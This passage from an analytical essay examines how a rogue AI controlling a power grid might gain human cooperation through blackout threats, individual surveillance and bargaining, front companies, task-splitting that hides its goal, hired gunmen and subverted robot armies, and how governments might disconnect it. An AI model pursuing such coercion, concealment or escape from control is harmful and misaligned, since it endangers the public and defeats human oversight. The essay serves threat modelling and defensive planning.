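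The third row matters more. The AI could warn the government that it would black out the region if police arrested anyone at the data centre. If ministers believed this and held back, the technicians would be fairly safe without any guards. None of the seven cases includes a controller that protected its helpers this way, so it's an open question whether it would work. Colonial Pipeline suggests it might not, since DarkSide's attack on a vital fuel supply led the American government to pursue the gang. Ministers might also reason that each day they obeyed would make the AI harder to remove.

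Besides the technicians, the AI needs people to deliver spare parts, supply fuel to the power stations and repair lines after a storm. Many grid workers would probably stay at their posts whatever they thought of the AI, as engineers in occupied Ukraine did, because their neighbours need heat and water. But an engineer who is willing to keep a hospital's lights on may also be willing to go to a substation and disconnect the data centre. It may take only one or two people to cut off the AI's power this way, while the AI has to persuade 40 to help it.

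The AI also has to persuade the technicians that it will keep its promises. It could pay them every evening, so that they would never risk more than a day's wages. A promise to look after them in ten years' time is harder to believe, because the AI might have no use for them once it had robots. It might then break its promise, just as the gang behind the Change Healthcare attack cheated its partner once its reputation stopped mattering. Thompson's patient AI would keep paying people for as long as they were productive, but that would not reassure technicians who expect a machine to replace them.

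### Individual surveillance and millions of bargains

An AI might be able to watch every technician all day, which few states could do. Shulman thought the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones would be enough to monitor everyone alive. He thought this would let an AI defeat the kind of insurgency that wore down American forces in Vietnam and Afghanistan. An AI that read every message and payment might catch enough defectors to make up for its punishments being milder than an armed group's. Where it could switch off single meters and accounts, it could also punish people individually and avoid angering everyone with a general blackout.

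In Shulman's scenario, though, the government has already surrendered, and the AI has military dominance and can use force against anyone it finds. Without that force, surveillance mostly helps the AI notice refusals, and doesn't make the penalty for refusing any worse. People can also leave their phones at home, and recording every conversation wouldn't reveal what they kept to themselves.

An AI's ability to bargain with millions of people at once would be a bigger change. Ransomware gangs give poorer victims a fixed price because negotiating takes too much time, and armies can't negotiate separately with every villager. An AI could tailor its offer to each technician, based on who was in debt or had a sick child. It also wouldn't need to persuade the average person. If 10,000 people in the region could do the work, it could approach them all and hire the 40 who objected least. Some of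 the 10,000 might well admire it.

This advantage is greatest where the AI can choose its helpers and weakest where it needs a particular person, such as the engineer on duty at a substation. Shulman himself cautioned that people resist persuasion and that propaganda is no "magic weapon". People can also compare offers. A technician who learned that a colleague was getting three times as much for the same work would probably ask for more, and might wonder what else the AI had told others.

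### Dependence on human maintenance

States depend on people too, but a state's officials, soldiers and taxpayers are its own citizens, and most of them grew up obeying it. An AI that had just seized a power grid would depend on people who had no such habit of obeying it. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes that this dependence would end once a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, which she thinks is plausible within 5 to 10 years. She explains in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026) that such systems would need mines, factories and chip plants, along with robots to run them all. The machines would also have to be able to repair themselves if a plague killed everyone.

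Until then, people could in theory defeat an AI by refusing to work. Thompson's threat to produce only for subsistence is a strike by all of humanity, and it has the usual weakness that each person does better by working while others strike. A strike by power workers would also hurt their neighbours before it hurt the AI, which could send whatever electricity remained to its own data centre first. A walkout by technicians would affect the AI more directly, but the effects might build up slowly as parts failed, giving the AI time to find replacements.

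As robots improved, the AI would need less and less human help, so people would lose their leverage, and the AI would have no reason to reward them. When a utility automates jobs, it also removes workers who might have refused an order.

### Acting through lawful institutions

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties if nobody knew it had taken control. The technicians would think they worked for an ordinary company, so they would feel no guilt. The government would have no reason to arrest them, so q would be zero. The AI would only have to pay normal wages, without threatening anyone. It might hold the data centre through a company with human directors, much like Karnofsky's headquarters.

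People often do jobs without knowing what they are for. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an AI agent that hires people for a crime to the planner in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. Each task may look harmless, so *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends that marketplaces check combinations of tasks as well as single ones. Someone who delivers a package without knowing it is for such an agent has helped the agent but has not collaborated with it. The distinction is less clear for people who know that their employer is an AI but don't know its goal. They have accepted its authority over their work, but may stop if they learn what the goal is.

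A lawful company also has police protection. Its managers could call the police if protesters tried to shut down the data centre, and could sue a supplier that broke a contract. The AI would rely on the state's armed presence, as Twitter and American banks do, and could lose that protection overnight if the government turned against it.

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, officials would come to rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to enforce them, and might no longer understand the system well enough to object. No one would have to choose between the AI and the state, because the AI would be running much of the state. The AI would then have what Mann called infrastructural power, which states first gained by being useful. An AI seems more likely to get wide and lasting cooperation this way than by cutting people off from payments, power or communications,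 but it would have to behave well enough, for long enough, that people keep handing over control.

### Robots and hired gunmen

The evidence from civil wars would apply much more directly to an AI that had armed men or machines. It might need surprisingly few of them, judging by al-Shabaab's hold on businesses in Mogadishu. Even a small chance of being killed for refusing would probably matter more to the technicians than losing their electricity and money. Guards who kept the police away from the data centre would also help the AI by reducing q.

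Shulman thought an AI could steal money and hire criminals, who might not know whom they were working for. But hired gunmen, like technicians, can refuse to cooperate, and they are more dangerous. They can take the money and leave, sell information about the AI to the police, or demand more once it depends on them. An armed group controls its fighters partly through commanders who can punish them, and an AI would need somebody willing to do that job.

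Robots would not desert for better pay. Shulman thought rival powers might build large automated armies for fear of falling behind, and that an AI might already have subverted the software. In that case, governments would find out only when the machines stopped obeying. Such an army would not make an AI self-sufficient, because it would still need ammunition, spare parts and electricity, but it could guard a data centre and post a sentry in a village. It would also remove soldiers' ability to refuse to fire, which Kulveit and colleagues consider a very important check.

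### Disconnecting an AI

An AI, unlike a state, might disappear if its enemies cut a cable. Shulman thought an AI would be most vulnerable early on, because large server farms are easy to identify, and that it would therefore try to hide. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that sanctions, legal liability and even military force might stop working once an AI could copy itself and had secured its own computing power or energy. An AI in one data centre is much easier to stop than one with copies in many countries.

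In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three drastic responses to an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. The United States could explode nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, try to shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power. Vermeer found none of these options reliable.

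The nuclear option might not disable well-shielded computers, but it could wreck the power systems people would need to fight back, and other nuclear states might mistake it for an attack. One country probably couldn't shut down the internet completely because it has so many alternative routes. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate, and restoring the connection too early would end the containment. The hunting programs don't exist yet and might themselves escape control.

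Local measures are more promising. Vermeer left them out because the analysis covered only options with global reach, but suggested that authorities who knew where the AI was might do better to cut power to a cluster of data centres or a region. In the technicians' case, a crew could isolate one building and leave the rest of the region connected. If the AI had spread to every data centre in the region, the crew might have to black out hospitals as well, and the government might hesitate for as long as the AI needed.

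Officials would also have to establish that an AI was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2025), participants played the president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, because the answer would shape how other countries responded. A government could start a war if it mistook an AI for a foreign army, and would have no reason to act if it thought the AI was an ordinary company.

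Vermeer concluded that countries should plan and coordinate before a crisis. For infrastructure, much of this would mean making disconnection less disruptive. If engineers can run a grid by hand and shops still take cash, a government can cut off an AI without cutting off everyone else, and its threat to do so becomes easier to believe. The same preparations would give each technician better substitutes. In the example, raising s from 0.4 to 0.9 would reduce the AI's threat from $11,400 to $1,900.
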